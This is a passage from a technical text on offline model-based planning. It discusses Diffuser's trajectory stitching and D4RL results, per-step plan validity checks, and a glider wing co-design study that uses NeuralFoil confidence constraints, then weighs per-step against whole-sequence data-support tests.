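Diffuser models whole trajectories, but a plan it produces does not have to resemble any recorded trajectory as a whole. Each denoising step adjusts a column using only nearby columns, and repeating this makes the plan consistent from end to end. After training only on straight paths, the model produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight pieces where they crossed. This is closer to judging short sequences, as in the factory example, than to searching for a recorded run that matches the whole plan.

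In mazes where reaching the goal can take hundreds of steps, Diffuser scored 119.5 on average, where 100 matches a reference expert. A conventional planner with the true dynamics scored 16.2, which means much of Diffuser's advantage must come from better long-range search rather than from avoiding model errors. On nine D4RL datasets, Diffuser averaged 77.5, compared with 72.9 for MOReL and 42.1 for MOPO. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a dynamics model inside a conventional planner, the planner performed no better than random.

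A plan can also have a high density overall even though one of its steps is impossible. Suppose the log-density of each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Over 100 steps, the total has a standard deviation of 10 nats. A step 10 nats below average is 10 standard deviations below average for a single step, but it lowers the total by only one standard deviation.

It therefore helps to check a generated plan step by step, by feeding each planned state and action into a separate one-step model and comparing its prediction with the next state in the plan. If the model predicts that an object at position 2.0 will move to 2.5, but the plan puts it at 4.0, the gap is 1.5. The largest gap is more informative than the average because one bad step in 100 barely changes the average. This check is reliable only where the one-step model had training data. Another check is to add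 some noise to the plan, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure how much the plan changes. A large change suggests that the original plan was unlike the training data.

### Requiring validity only along the optimal path

In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimise the wing of a small glider together with its manoeuvres. They use exact equations of motion, and predict the forces on the wing with a neural network, NeuralFoil. Its inputs are the wing's shape, its angle to the airflow and its Reynolds number, which depends on speed and size. NeuralFoil also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which falls as the inputs move away from its training data.

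For each wing shape, a solver finds the best manoeuvres over 100 to 200 time steps. The design constraint then requires a confidence of at least 0.6 at grid points near the flight conditions in those manoeuvres. After each change to the wing, the solver recalculates the manoeuvres, which updates the grid points that the constraint checks. Requiring high confidence in all possible flight conditions would reject good wings because of conditions they never meet, while checking a fixed list could miss some that occur in flight.

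Affinita and colleagues tested the constraint on the task of landing in the shortest distance. Without it, the predicted cost was 17% lower, but confidence fell almost to zero and the upper surface of the wing crossed the lower one. XFoil, the simulator that produced NeuralFoil's training data, failed at 92% of the points near the flight path, and the median error at the rest was 13%. With the constraint, confidence was 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

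This test checks each step separately, but the solver plans each manoeuvre to its end, so a dead end within the manoeuvre would show up as low confidence further along the path. The test assumes that history doesn't matter, because the predicted forces depend only on current conditions. In one task, the glider pitches up sharply and stalls to land on a perch, and the real airflow during such a manoeuvre can also depend on how quickly the wing reached its current angle. XFoil makes the same assumption as the test, so checking the design in XFoil can't reveal this error.

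### Choosing between the two

Testing whether the training data supports each step is the better choice when the measured state includes everything that affects the next state, small deviations shrink over time, and the planner can observe and replan. Its advantage is greatest when the records contain many good steps but few good runs. If a wrong step can't be undone, the test also has to account for what follows, as the Lyapunov density model does, or the planner has to check the plan to its end. Testing longer sequences becomes necessary when important variables are hidden or the plan must run without feedback.

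An engineer can test some of these conditions on held-out runs. Comparing the model's errors after one, ten and 50 predicted steps shows how quickly they accumulate. If adding earlier steps to the model's inputs makes its next-step predictions more accurate, the recorded state is probably missing something. But the held-out runs have the same kinds of history as the training data. In the drug example, they would include no patient with ten doses, so the second test might not detect any effect of history even though the tenth dose is dangerous.
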